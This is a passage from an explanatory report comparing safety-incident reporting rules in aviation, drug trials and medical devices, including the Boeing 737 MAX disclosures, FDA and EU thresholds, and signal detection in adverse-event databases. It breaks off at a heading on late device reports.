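A manufacturer may learn of a danger from an engineering analysis, without any event in the air. The main American reporting rule for manufacturers is section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 21.3). It lists occurrences such as fires, the loss of more than one hydraulic system, and the failure of more than one airspeed or altitude instrument. But a company doesn't have to report every serious defect, according to a training sheet by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair businesses. The rule requires a company to report failures, malfunctions and defects that it has determined resulted in a listed occurrence, and defects in products already delivered that it determines could result in one.

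The company must report within 24 hours after it "has determined" that a reportable failure or defect has occurred, according to the rule text that ARSA reproduces in a second sheet. The rule sets no deadline for making that determination. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs, sets out a similar order of steps in *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*. Companies collect and investigate safety events, then decide whether to report them.

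Europe has a similar problem. A design company has 72 hours to report, but EASA starts the clock when the company's internal process concludes that a condition is unsafe or potentially unsafe. The evidence standard is explicitly lower, though, since a defect that "may result" in an unsafe condition is enough.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 830 | Aircraft operator | An accident or listed event | Immediately |
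| Regulation 376/2014, individuals | Pilots, mechanics, controllers and others | Becoming aware of a listed event | 72 hours |
| Regulation 376/2014, organisations | Airlines, airports and others | Becoming aware of a listed event, usually through the individual's report | 72 hours |
| Regulation 376/2014, design companies | The company | Its own finding that a condition is or may be unsafe | 72 hours |
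| 14 CFR 21.3 | Manufacturer | Its own determination that a reportable failure or defect has occurred | 24 hours |

The 24-hour limit is probably the easiest to postpone, even though it looks stricter than any of the European ones. A manufacturer can spend months deciding what a defect means and still meet the limit by reporting within a day of deciding. An airline can't put off an engine fire in the same way.

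### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a single faulty sensor on each aircraft repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had evidence of the danger six years before the first crash. In a 2012 simulator session, MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, and a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and respond. The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes, found that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds and that the pilot described the condition as "catastrophic". In an email of November 1, 2012, quoted by Fortune (2020), one employee told another that the reaction time was long.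 According to CBS News, six internal reports recorded the result over several years, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the slow pilot reaction it saw in a simulator in 2012. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes the committee's explanation that employees kept the data from the FAA "because there was no specific requirement to do so". Section 21.3 did not apply because it covers failures and defects in products that a company has made, and Boeing had not yet built a 737 MAX. The slow reaction was a discovery about a design and involved no event or defective part that Boeing could report.

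The evidence was also limited. One slow response by one pilot couldn't establish how quickly airline crews in general would react, and an engineer could honestly have called it inconclusive. But the safety of MCAS depended on the assumption that pilots would react in about four seconds, and the test was a good reason to doubt that assumption.

The FAA missed a second piece of information in 2016. Boeing later admitted, in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had learned that MCAS could operate at lower speeds than the FAA's training specialists believed. The pilots didn't tell the specialists, who then left MCAS out of their report on what 737 MAX pilots needed to learn. (A jury acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.)

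The third case involved an ordinary defect in aircraft that customers were already flying. A cockpit alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow gave different readings. The FAA had certified the alert as standard equipment, but it didn't work on about 80% of the fleet, according to the committee's findings as reported by Business Jet Traveler. Boeing says its engineers discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company reviewed the problem, concluded that the missing alert didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later software update. It told the FAA in November 2018, after the first crash.

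It was already clear, without more tests, that the alert was missing. Section 21.3 left Boeing to judge whether that mattered. Boeing had decided that it didn't, so the 24-hour reporting period never began. A list like the one for pilots would have worked better here if it had included an entry such as "a required safety feature does not work as certified". Boeing would then have had to report in 2017, whatever it thought about the risk.

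An earlier report might not have prevented the crashes, since the FAA also rated the problem as low risk when it learned about the alert. But it would have let the FAA consider the defect together with whatever else it knew and warn the airlines, most of which believed they had a working alert.

### The 2020 reform

The committee thought the simulator result was a strong reason to require disclosure, and Congress did so in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 105 of the act added two subsections to the statute on aircraft certification, according to amendment notes published by CounselStack. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, a description that closely fits MCAS. They must also disclose any failure they expect to have hazardous or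 catastrophic results.

Congress also gave manufacturers a continuing duty to tell the FAA if they discover something new that would materially alter what they have already submitted. This would probably have covered the 10-second reaction, as long as Boeing's submissions had relied on the four-second assumption. The duty is also easier to apply when a result is ambiguous, because an engineer only has to decide whether the result would change what the company has told the regulator, not whether the aircraft is dangerous.

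The company still decides what counts as a material change, and Congress left the FAA to set the deadline. The duty also depends on what the regulator originally asked for, because a new finding triggers a report only if it changes an assumption that was written down.

### NASA's confidential system

Sometimes only the people who made a mistake know it happened. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach instruction near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

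The FAA responded by paying for a confidential reporting system and asking NASA to run it, since pilots would be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may phone them for more detail. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and adds some of the reports to a public database.

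Reporting is voluntary, but it can protect pilots from penalties. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation if it was inadvertent, the pilot sent NASA a report in time, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must send the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have. The finding still stays on the pilot's record, and the FAA may use evidence from sources other than the report, such as radar data, to establish the violation.

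The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA also withholds the waiver when an event shows that a pilot isn't competent or qualified to fly. These exclusions leave the most serious events to the mandatory system and the police, and prevent people from using a NASA form to escape the consequences of deliberate wrongdoing.

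NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It warns users not to treat the totals as incident rates, because reporting is voluntary and some people have more reason to report than others. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed has a strong incentive to file within ten days, while someone whose mistake left no trace has much less. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous, or that a union has been encouraging its members to file. The totals can still show the minimum number of times a problem has occurred.

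Congress has also protected some safety information sent directly to the FAA. Under the U.S. Code, the agency generally can't release a report to the public if the sender submitted it voluntarily and no other law required the report.

### Just culture

EU law makes reporting mandatory but also tries to protect the people who report, through a principle called "just culture". Regulation 376/2014 defines this as a culture in which people are not punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A mechanic who fits the wrong part because two parts look alike should be able to report the mistake safely, but that protection should not extend to a mechanic who knowingly signs off work that nobody did.

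An employer may not penalise staff for what they report or because a colleague's report mentions them. A government must not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it learned about only from a report. If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin for another reason, the authorities may not use the report against the reporter or anyone else it mentions. National databases may not contain names. Each country must also have a body that hears complaints from people who think their employer has broken these rules.

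All of these rules except the ban on recording names have two exceptions. One is wilful misconduct. The other is a severe disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness therefore normally stays protected. Staying silent can be riskier than reporting, because someone who intentionally fails to report an event can lose the protection and face a penalty if a colleague reports it.

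The protection also has limits that might worry reporters. National criminal law takes precedence, so prosecutors in some countries can still act on what they learn from a report. Injured passengers can also still sue. Reports may be used to maintain or improve safety, which EASA interprets as allowing an authority to require more training or suspend a licence. A pilot who files a report can therefore lose the ability to fly, even if the authority considers the suspension a precaution.

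## How do drug-safety rules require reports before the cause is known?

Drug-safety rules require companies to report suspected reactions before anyone has proved that the drug caused them. Drug regulators can't rely on a list of events as aviation regulators do. A pilot who rejects a take-off knows that a listed event has happened, but a doctor whose patient has a heart attack while taking a new drug doesn't know whether the drug caused it. If companies had to report every illness among their patients, the real reactions would be lost among thousands of coincidences, and if they reported only proven reactions, the proof might take years. What counts as a suspicion depends on whether the drug is still in trials or already on sale.

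### Why one illness proves so little

Suppose 1,000 older people take a new drug for a year while another 1,000 take a placebo. If 2% of people their age have a heart attack in an ordinary year, each group will have about 20 heart attacks even if the drug is harmless, so the first one in the drug group is almost no evidence that the drug causes them. Even 35 heart attacks in the drug group against 20 in the placebo group would leave some doubt, because a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time if the drug had no effect.

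Now suppose one person taking the drug develops Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Only two people in a million normally get it each year, so chance would produce a case among 1,000 people in about one in 500 such trials. Doctors also know that drugs often cause the syndrome. One case is therefore strong evidence that the drug caused it, but not proof, because the patient may also have been taking an antibiotic that caused it.

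How strongly a single case suggests that a drug caused an illness depends mostly on how common the illness is without the drug. The American rule for drug trials relies on this distinction between rare and common illnesses.

### Serious, unexpected and suspected

The rule is 21 CFR 312.32, *IND safety reporting*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations. An IND is an "investigational new drug" application, which a company files with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a drug on people. The organisation responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, must send an urgent report to the FDA and to every doctor giving the drug in its trials if a reaction meets all three criteria: it is serious, unexpected and suspected of being caused by the drug.

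"Serious" describes an event's outcome: death, an immediate risk of death, a stay in hospital, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. Other events can qualify on medical judgement, such as convulsions that a doctor treats without admitting the patient. An event counts as serious if either the sponsor or the trial doctor considers it so. But a seizure isn't life-threatening merely because a worse one could have killed the patient. European aviation analysts do nearly the opposite when they rate a near collision by the crash it might have caused.

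Whether a reaction is "unexpected" depends on the investigator's brochure, in which the sponsor tells trial doctors about the drug's known risks. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure omits it or describes only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. A reaction known only from similar drugs also counts as unexpected until someone has it with this drug. Staff can apply this test fairly easily by comparing the event with the brochure, and the test directs urgent reports towards new information.

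The word "unexpected" confuses people. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021 draft, finalised in December 2025 with changes to its advice on pooled data) distinguishes "expected" from "anticipated". A heart attack in a 75-year-old is anticipated, because people of that age have them. It is also "unexpected" under the rule, because the brochure doesn't list heart attacks if nobody suspects the drug of causing them. Only the third criterion can keep such cases out of the urgent reports.

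To meet that criterion, a reaction must be "suspected", which means there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The FDA says deciding this is usually the most difficult of the three decisions.

### What makes a possibility reasonable

The Code of Federal Regulations used "reasonable possibility" in the 1980s but didn't tie it to evidence. Almost any illness could be due to a new drug, and the FDA received many reports from which it learned little. According to Contract Pharma, the agency blamed its own ambiguous wording. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) amended the rule, which now defines a reasonable possibility as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship" and gives three examples of such evidence.

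A single case is enough to require a report if the illness is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs. Examples include Stevens-Johnson syndrome and liver injury.

A few cases of a medical problem can be enough to require a report even if drugs don't commonly cause it, as long as it is rare among the people in the trial. The rule's example is a ruptured tendon. The FDA says sponsors will often need more than one case, but that a single case may be enough if, for instance, the problem began soon after a dose or came back when the patient took the drug again.

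For common illnesses, such as heart attacks in older people, the sponsor has to compare how often the illness occurs across the trial with the drug and without it. The sponsor should not send urgent reports of individual cases while the illness occurs at about the normal rate.

Nobody has a formula for deciding when a pattern becomes a reasonable possibility. The FDA suggests looking at the size of the difference, whether higher doses make it larger, whether other trials show it too, and whether animal studies or the drug's chemistry offer an explanation. It also warns that waiting for a statistically significant difference may delay the report of a real danger. In the example above, 35 heart attacks against 20 would narrowly miss the conventional 5% cut-off for significance, but a sponsor that had also seen heart damage in animals should probably still report the difference.

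Sponsors may set their own reporting thresholds in advance, in a safety plan that lists the illnesses they anticipate. If the FDA later disagrees about whether a report was due, it will look mainly at how the sponsor reached its decision, so the agency suggests that sponsors keep records of analyses that didn't lead to a report. This seems sensible, because competent people could disagree about whether to report. It gives some protection to a sponsor that made a careful but wrong decision, and lets the FDA check how careful the sponsor was.

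The trial doctor and the sponsor both judge whether the drug caused the harm, but in the United States the sponsor's judgment determines whether to send an urgent report. The FDA says a sponsor that finds no evidence that the drug caused the harm should not send one, even if the doctor thinks it did. International guidance recommends reporting if either of them suspects the drug, so a sponsor running one trial in several countries may face different instructions about the same patient.

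Reporting is also difficult because most large trials are blinded, meaning that patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug. For a single striking case, the sponsor normally looks up what the patient was taking, and if it was the placebo there is nothing to report. Comparing heart attack rates between the drug and placebo groups could mean revealing the treatment of many patients, which could bias the rest of the trial. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* that the final guidance revised the recommended analyses to reduce the need to reveal patients' treatments.

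### When the time limit starts

The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after it "determines" that the information qualifies. Similar wording for aircraft manufacturers let Boeing withhold news of a missing cockpit alert for about a year. The drug rule leaves less room for such a delay. If an unexpected and suspected reaction kills a patient or puts them at immediate risk of death, the sponsor has seven days from first receiving the information. The FDA also expects the 15 days to run from receipt for other striking single cases, because it is immediately clear that they qualify. The rule also requires sponsors to review and investigate all safety information promptly.

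A pattern of adverse events has no natural date from which to count a reporting deadline. The first heart attack in a trial may happen a year before anyone could know that there are too many, so a deadline counted from that day would pass before anyone could report the pattern. The FDA changed the wording for this reason. The drawback is that "promptly" becomes the only limit on how long a sponsor can study a worrying difference before deciding what it means.

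| What the company has | Example | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One striking case in a trial | Stevens-Johnson syndrome | 15 days, normally from receiving the information |
| A few unusual cases in a trial | Ruptured tendons | 15 days from deciding that they qualify |
| A pattern across a trial | More heart attacks with the drug than without it | 15 days from deciding that it qualifies |
| An unexpected death or immediate risk of death, with evidence against the drug | Fatal liver failure | 7 days from receiving the information |
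| An animal or laboratory finding | Birth defects in rats | 15 days from deciding that it qualifies |
| An unprompted report about a drug on sale | A doctor's letter about one patient's liver failure | 15 days from having four basic facts |

The report doesn't have to establish what caused the event. The sponsor must compare the case with similar ones it has already reported, and must send follow-up information as soon as it has any. If an investigation shows that an event is reportable after all, the sponsor then has 15 days to report it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a report isn't necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the sponsor may still deny that it did.

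### Findings from animals and the laboratory

A sponsor may have to report a danger before anyone in a trial has fallen ill. It must report animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug. The rule's examples are evidence that the drug causes genetic mutations, cancer or birth defects, or that it badly damages an organ at about the dose people will receive. This applies no matter who did the experiment, so a university's unpublished paper counts if the sponsor obtains it.

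"Significant" is as vague here as in the AI companies' thresholds, but the rule adds that such a finding would ordinarily lead the sponsor to make a safety-related change to the trial, the brochure or the consent form that patients sign. The FDA's examples include closer monitoring, a pause in recruitment, and ending the trial. A toxicologist who can't estimate how many people the drug would harm may still be sure that patients should hear about the result before their next dose.

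This is the drug rule closest to the case of the AI developer with the odd log, who also has a worrying test result and no victim. It has two weaknesses. The sponsor decides both whether to change the trial and whether the finding is significant, so a sponsor that wants to avoid rewriting the consent form has a motive to play the finding down. The FDA also lets sponsors hold back a result that is "too preliminary to interpret without replication or further investigation". That is reasonable for one strange result in a dish of cells, which may well be a mistake, but the rule sets no deadline for repeating the experiment.

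The duty to report such findings continues after a drug is approved. Under international guidance, companies should inform regulators as soon as possible if an animal or laboratory study of a drug on sale unexpectedly suggests a significant risk to people.

### Once a drug is on sale, the rules presume suspicion

After a drug is approved, the company hears about illnesses from doctors, patients, journalists and lawyers, usually with no placebo group for comparison. The trial rule's evidence standard would be hard to apply to such reports, which may be only a two-line email, so the standard is lower. Drug regulators and the industry agree common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets out this approach in a guideline. The EU adopted it as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), and it took effect there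 in March 2026, though many details still depend on national law.

To be valid, a report of a reaction must contain at least four things:

- an adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical occurrence
- a drug that may be responsible
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

"Identifiable" means only that the person exists. A patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous if the company knows that a real person made the report. A forum username isn't enough by itself. A statement that "a few patients" had a reaction isn't enough either, and the company should follow it up until it can connect the reaction with a particular patient. These conditions keep out rumours and help the company recognise duplicates, and none of them requires an opinion about the cause.

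Under the guideline, an unsolicited report from a doctor or patient implies a suspicion that the drug caused the reaction, even if the sender doesn't know or state the cause. The company's own experts may think the drug wasn't the cause, but the company can't withhold the report for that reason. The 15-day limit applies to reactions that are serious and unexpected, judged against the drug's official labelling. A company that isn't sure whether a reaction is unexpected must treat it as unexpected. Countries differ on whether serious reactions already on the label also need an urgent report.

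The presumption doesn't apply when the company sought the information, for example through a study or a patient support programme. The company then reports a case only if it or the original reporter sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. This is probably because people who report a case unprompted usually have a reason to suspect the drug, whereas a study may record every illness its patients have.

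The time limit starts when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to see that the four elements are present. A call to a call-centre worker can therefore be enough, even if no medical committee has met. New medical information starts another 15 days for a follow-up report, but correcting the company's own typing error doesn't. As in aviation, most of the judgement comes after the report arrives. The rules on medical devices and infectious diseases also accept suspected cases, though they do so differently.

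### How weak reports become a signal

The result is a database of reports that mean little individually. Regulators search it for signals, which are hints of a new link between a drug and an illness that merit investigation. The raw totals are hard to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. The drugs may have become more harmful, or doctors may have reported a larger share of reactions.

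The database alone can't show how many people took each drug, so analysts can't calculate from it how often a reaction occurs. They compare reports with other reports instead. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which starts from four numbers. Here they are for an imaginary drug and liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 12 | b = 488 |
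| All other drugs | c = 240 | d = 59,760 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Liver failure makes up 12 of the 500 reports about this drug, or 2.4%. For all other drugs, it makes up 240 of 60,000, or 0.4%. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2.4 divided by 0.4, which is 6. If this drug had the same share as the others, its 500 reports would include two of liver failure.

By the usual convention, a pair counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four numbers are from what one would expect if the drug and the illness were unrelated, in which case a value of 4 or more would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. The imaginary drug scores about 48, so it easily passes. Passing doesn't prove that a drug and an illness are related, because a computer that checks 1,000 drugs against 1,000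 illnesses makes a million comparisons, and some pairs will pass by luck.

A PRR of 6 also doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. Doctors may prescribe it to people who already have liver disease, or a newspaper article may have prompted doctors to report liver problems that they would otherwise have ignored. Duplicates can inflate the PRR too, because a patient, a doctor and a pharmacist may all report the same case. If eight of the 12 reports were duplicates, the PRR would fall to about 2.

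The PRR can also change for reasons unrelated to the liver. If a television programme about nausea led to 500 extra reports of nausea with this drug, the same 12 reports of liver failure would be out of 1,000, and the PRR would halve to 3. A low PRR is therefore weak evidence that a drug is safe.

After a signal appears, people have to read the individual cases and look for better evidence, such as a study that follows a known number of patients. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on drug monitoring treats identifying a signal and interpreting it as separate tasks. Identifying signals takes few enough resources that a regulator can do it across the whole database. The regulator can accept many false alarms because the signals are interpreted before anyone draws a conclusion about the drug.

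### Most reactions never reach the regulator

These rules don't work for reactions that nobody reports. The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of reactions reported with the number found by closer monitoring in hospitals or general practice. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, the 12 reports of liver failure would represent 200 patients.

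*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives mixed evidence on whether doctors report the worst reactions. Over six years, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a more extensive form of Stevens-Johnson syndrome. At a single Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report, as did 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction.

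Under-reporting would barely change the PRR if every reaction had the same 6% chance of reaching the database, because all four numbers would shrink in proportion. But differences as large as those between Canada and the Australian centre suggest that the chance is far from equal, and a drug whose users or doctors report more diligently can look worse than it is.

Some people don't report because they never suspect the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a 2022 survey of 132 health professionals, found that 78% of the 55 who had never reported a reaction said they would have done so if they had come across one. It seems unlikely that they would see none in a whole career, and some had probably seen reactions without recognising them. Others suspect a reaction but don't report it, and 38% of the 132 said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Some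 don't know how to report. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that this was true of about a third of health professionals.

Companies can also weaken the reports they do send. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of a reaction. Under the ICH guideline, companies should include the reporter's own words, or an accurate translation, which makes it harder to tone down an alarming description.

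### Most urgent trial reports add nothing

Drug trials have the opposite problem, which is too many uninformative reports. The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or about 48 a day. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues (2016) randomly selected 160 of the reports the office received in 2015 and found only 22 (14%) informative. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 20%. The study came from FDA staff who had to read such reports. It covered only cancer drugs, whose patients are often very ill already, so reports in other fields may be more informative.

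According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), 54% of the reports described reactions that were already in the brochure or labelling. Only 38 of the 160 met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that would be likely in such patients without the drug, leaving the 22. Many of the reports therefore described real reactions that the FDA already knew about, and the sponsor could have learned this from its own brochure.

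The 2010 rule was supposed to stop this, but the number of urgent reports per drug application rose slightly after it. Jarow and colleagues blamed differences between countries' rules, sponsors' fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for reporting patterns. According to the Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. A sponsor loses little by sending a needless report, but it may have to explain itself in court if it holds back a report and another patient dies. Most of the burden falls on the FDA and the trial doctors, who have to find the important report among all the others.

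Byatt, Mileham and colleagues, in *Assessing an ASCO Decision Aid for Improving the Accuracy and Attribution*, note that trial doctors often tell sponsors that an event is serious when it isn't, or blame the drug without good reason. They assessed an American Society of Clinical Oncology tool meant to help doctors classify events correctly. Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports*, listed serious events that lung cancer patients are likely to have regardless of the drug, so that sponsors can agree in advance which ones to count and compare instead of reporting one by one.

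The FDA has mostly responded with clearer instructions and better forms. After a successful pilot, it planned to move to digital reports, which are easier to search for real signals, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*. The final guidance of December 2025 gives more advice on analysing patterns, including for small trials and rare diseases, where there may be too few patients to compare. It keeps the three criteria that 122 of the 160 audited reports failed to meet.

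## How do medical-device and infectious-disease rules treat suspected cases?

Rules on medical devices and infectious diseases also require reports of suspected cases, but they handle uncertainty differently from the drug rules. A device manufacturer must report some failures that hurt nobody, and in the EU it must report even when it is unsure whether the rules require a report. Health authorities classify each patient as a suspected, probable or confirmed case and update the classification as evidence arrives.

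### What "reasonably suggests" means

In the United States, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Part 803 in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to report to the FDA when it has information that "reasonably suggests" that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Both "suggests" and "may have" lower the threshold, so a company that thinks the patient's illness was the more likely cause must still report if the device could reasonably have played a part.

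Any information can meet this standard, including a nurse's opinion. The manufacturer can skip the report only if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device wasn't involved. Having no evidence either way doesn't qualify for this exception. A manufacturer that uses it must keep the information on file for at least two years, where FDA inspectors can read it.

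The drug rules reserve most urgent reports for unexpected reactions, but FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains that device manufacturers must report a death or serious injury even if the label lists it as a risk. This means that manufacturers don't have to judge whether the event was expected, and that the FDA receives a great many reports, roughly 3,600 a day between late 2019 and the end of 2022.

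### Failures that hurt nobody

A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or otherwise doesn't perform as intended. The current rule (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*) requires the manufacturer to report a malfunction if a recurrence would be "likely" to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

The FDA tells manufacturers to presume that any malfunction will recur, so they do not have to estimate the chance of recurrence, even though a plain reading of the rule would require it. They must still judge whether a recurrence could hurt someone, but a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote", which is a much lower bar than the ordinary meaning of "likely".

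If a device malfunction has already killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again. The company must then keep reporting new cases of it, including harmless ones. It can stop after two years without another death or serious injury, or earlier if it has data showing that the risk is remote and the FDA grants an exemption.

Malfunctions made up about 65% of the device reports in the period above, so a rule limited to deaths and injuries would have missed them. But a malfunction rule depends on a specification of what the device should do. A pump set to deliver 5 millilitres an hour has clearly failed if it delivers none, but few AI developers have written down what their models should do in comparable detail.

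### Who in the company has to know

The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, starting when any employee has the information, even a salesperson who hears about a death in conversation. The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to train all staff, including marketing and legal staff, to pass on complaints immediately.

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* sets a five-working-day limit for reportable events that call for action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The five days start only when the information reaches someone who supervises technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or whose job includes handling adverse-event reports. The FDA doesn't expect non-technical staff to recognise such a danger, which seems sensible because it takes some expertise to see from one stopped pump that thousands more might stop.

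The danger may emerge from an analysis of trends rather than a single event. The FDA can also demand in writing that a manufacturer submit five-day reports of a particular kind of event, which lets the agency speed up reporting once it is worried.

A company could postpone a report despite the 30-day limit. If a complaint needs investigation before the company can tell whether it is reportable, the FDA asks only, in its guidance, that the company investigate "in a timely manner" and then report within the limit. Aircraft manufacturers can similarly postpone a report by putting off their determination that a defect is reportable.

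A company can file an incomplete report. It sends what it knows or could reasonably find out, and explains what is missing and how it tried to get it. If it later learns more, it has 30 days to send a follow-up report.

### A report is not an admission

Under Part 803, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that they did. The FDA's separate rule on repairs and recalls (eCFR, *Reports of corrections and removals*) has a similar clause. Without such clauses, a lawyer might advise a company to wait for proof, because a report that a pump "may have contributed" to a death could be read as an admission of fault.

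Manufacturers' device reports have fairly little protection from use in lawsuits. The FDA can release them after removing trade secrets and patients' details, and it posts them in an online database called MAUDE, where an injured patient's lawyer can use them to decide what to investigate. Hospitals' reports have stronger protection because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act generally bars their use in private lawsuits unless the hospital knew the information was false.

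### The European rule for doubtful cases

The EU's device law has a similar rule in Article 87, *Reporting of serious incidents and field safety corrective actions* (European Union, 2017). A serious incident is a malfunction, side-effect or other problem with a device on the market that led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health.

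The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) normally gives medical-device manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. They have 10 days if somebody died or suffered an unanticipated serious decline in health, and two days if there is a serious public health threat. They should report sooner if they can. If they can't complete the report in time, they may submit an incomplete one first and a complete one later.

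Under Article 87(7), a manufacturer that learns of an incident and is unsure whether it is reportable must still report it within the normal time limit. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national regulators agree how to interpret the law, takes the same approach to severity. According to MDCG (2023), a manufacturer that can't rule out that an incident could have led to death or another serious outcome must treat it as serious. The manufacturer should consider what would have happened if nobody had intervened, or if the patient had been more vulnerable.

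Under this rule, a company that hasn't reached a conclusion by the fifteenth day must report, so it gains little by delaying a decision. It can still deny that anything potentially reportable happened, but that is harder to defend than claiming the evidence was unclear.

The obvious drawback is more false alarms. Article 87 limits the number of reports somewhat by exempting side-effects that the manufacturer expects and has documented and quantified. The manufacturer instead tracks those for any significant increase.

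### One stopped pump under both systems

Suppose an infusion pump is giving a hospital patient a drug that keeps his blood pressure up. The pump stops without sounding an alarm. A nurse notices within a minute and connects another pump. The patient's blood pressure dips, then recovers. The nurse thinks the first pump failed, but the hospital's engineer can't reproduce the problem and suspects that somebody pressed pause. That afternoon the nurse mentions the problem to the manufacturer's sales representative.

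In the United States, the 30-day reporting period probably starts that afternoon, because the sales representative is an employee. The patient suffered no serious injury, so the event is reportable only as a malfunction. The manufacturer must presume that the malfunction would recur, and it can't assume that the next nurse would respond as quickly. It must therefore report the event if the pump did fail.

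The company still has to decide whether the pump failed. The FDA expects it to investigate and consider both the nurse's opinion and the engineer's. The company must report unless it reasonably concludes that the pump worked and somebody pressed pause, in which case it can keep its reasons on file and send nothing.

In the EU, the manufacturer has 15 days to report the incident, which still counts as serious because the patient might have died if the nurse hadn't intervened. If the manufacturer still doesn't know on the fifteenth day whether the pump failed, it must send an initial report that leaves the cause open. Even if there is proof that somebody pressed pause, the incident might still be reportable, because EU law also covers mistakes that a device's design encourages, such as accidentally pressing a pause button that is too easy to knock.

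Suppose three weeks later an engineer at the manufacturer finds 40 similar stops in the records of other pumps, and concludes that every pump with the same software needs an urgent repair. In the United States, the company has five working days to report this if she supervises technical staff or handles adverse-event reports. If she does neither, the five days don't start until she tells someone who does. In the EU, the company must report within two days if the fault is a serious public health threat.

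| What the manufacturer learns | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The pump may have failed, and a nurse prevented any harm | 30 days | 15 days |
| The patient died, and the pump may have contributed | 30 days | 10 days |
| Many pumps may share a dangerous fault that needs urgent action | 5 working days | 2 days |

Both systems would probably produce a report about the first pump. The European report would arrive sooner and wouldn't depend on how the company settled the disagreement between the nurse and the engineer.

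### Many device reports arrive late

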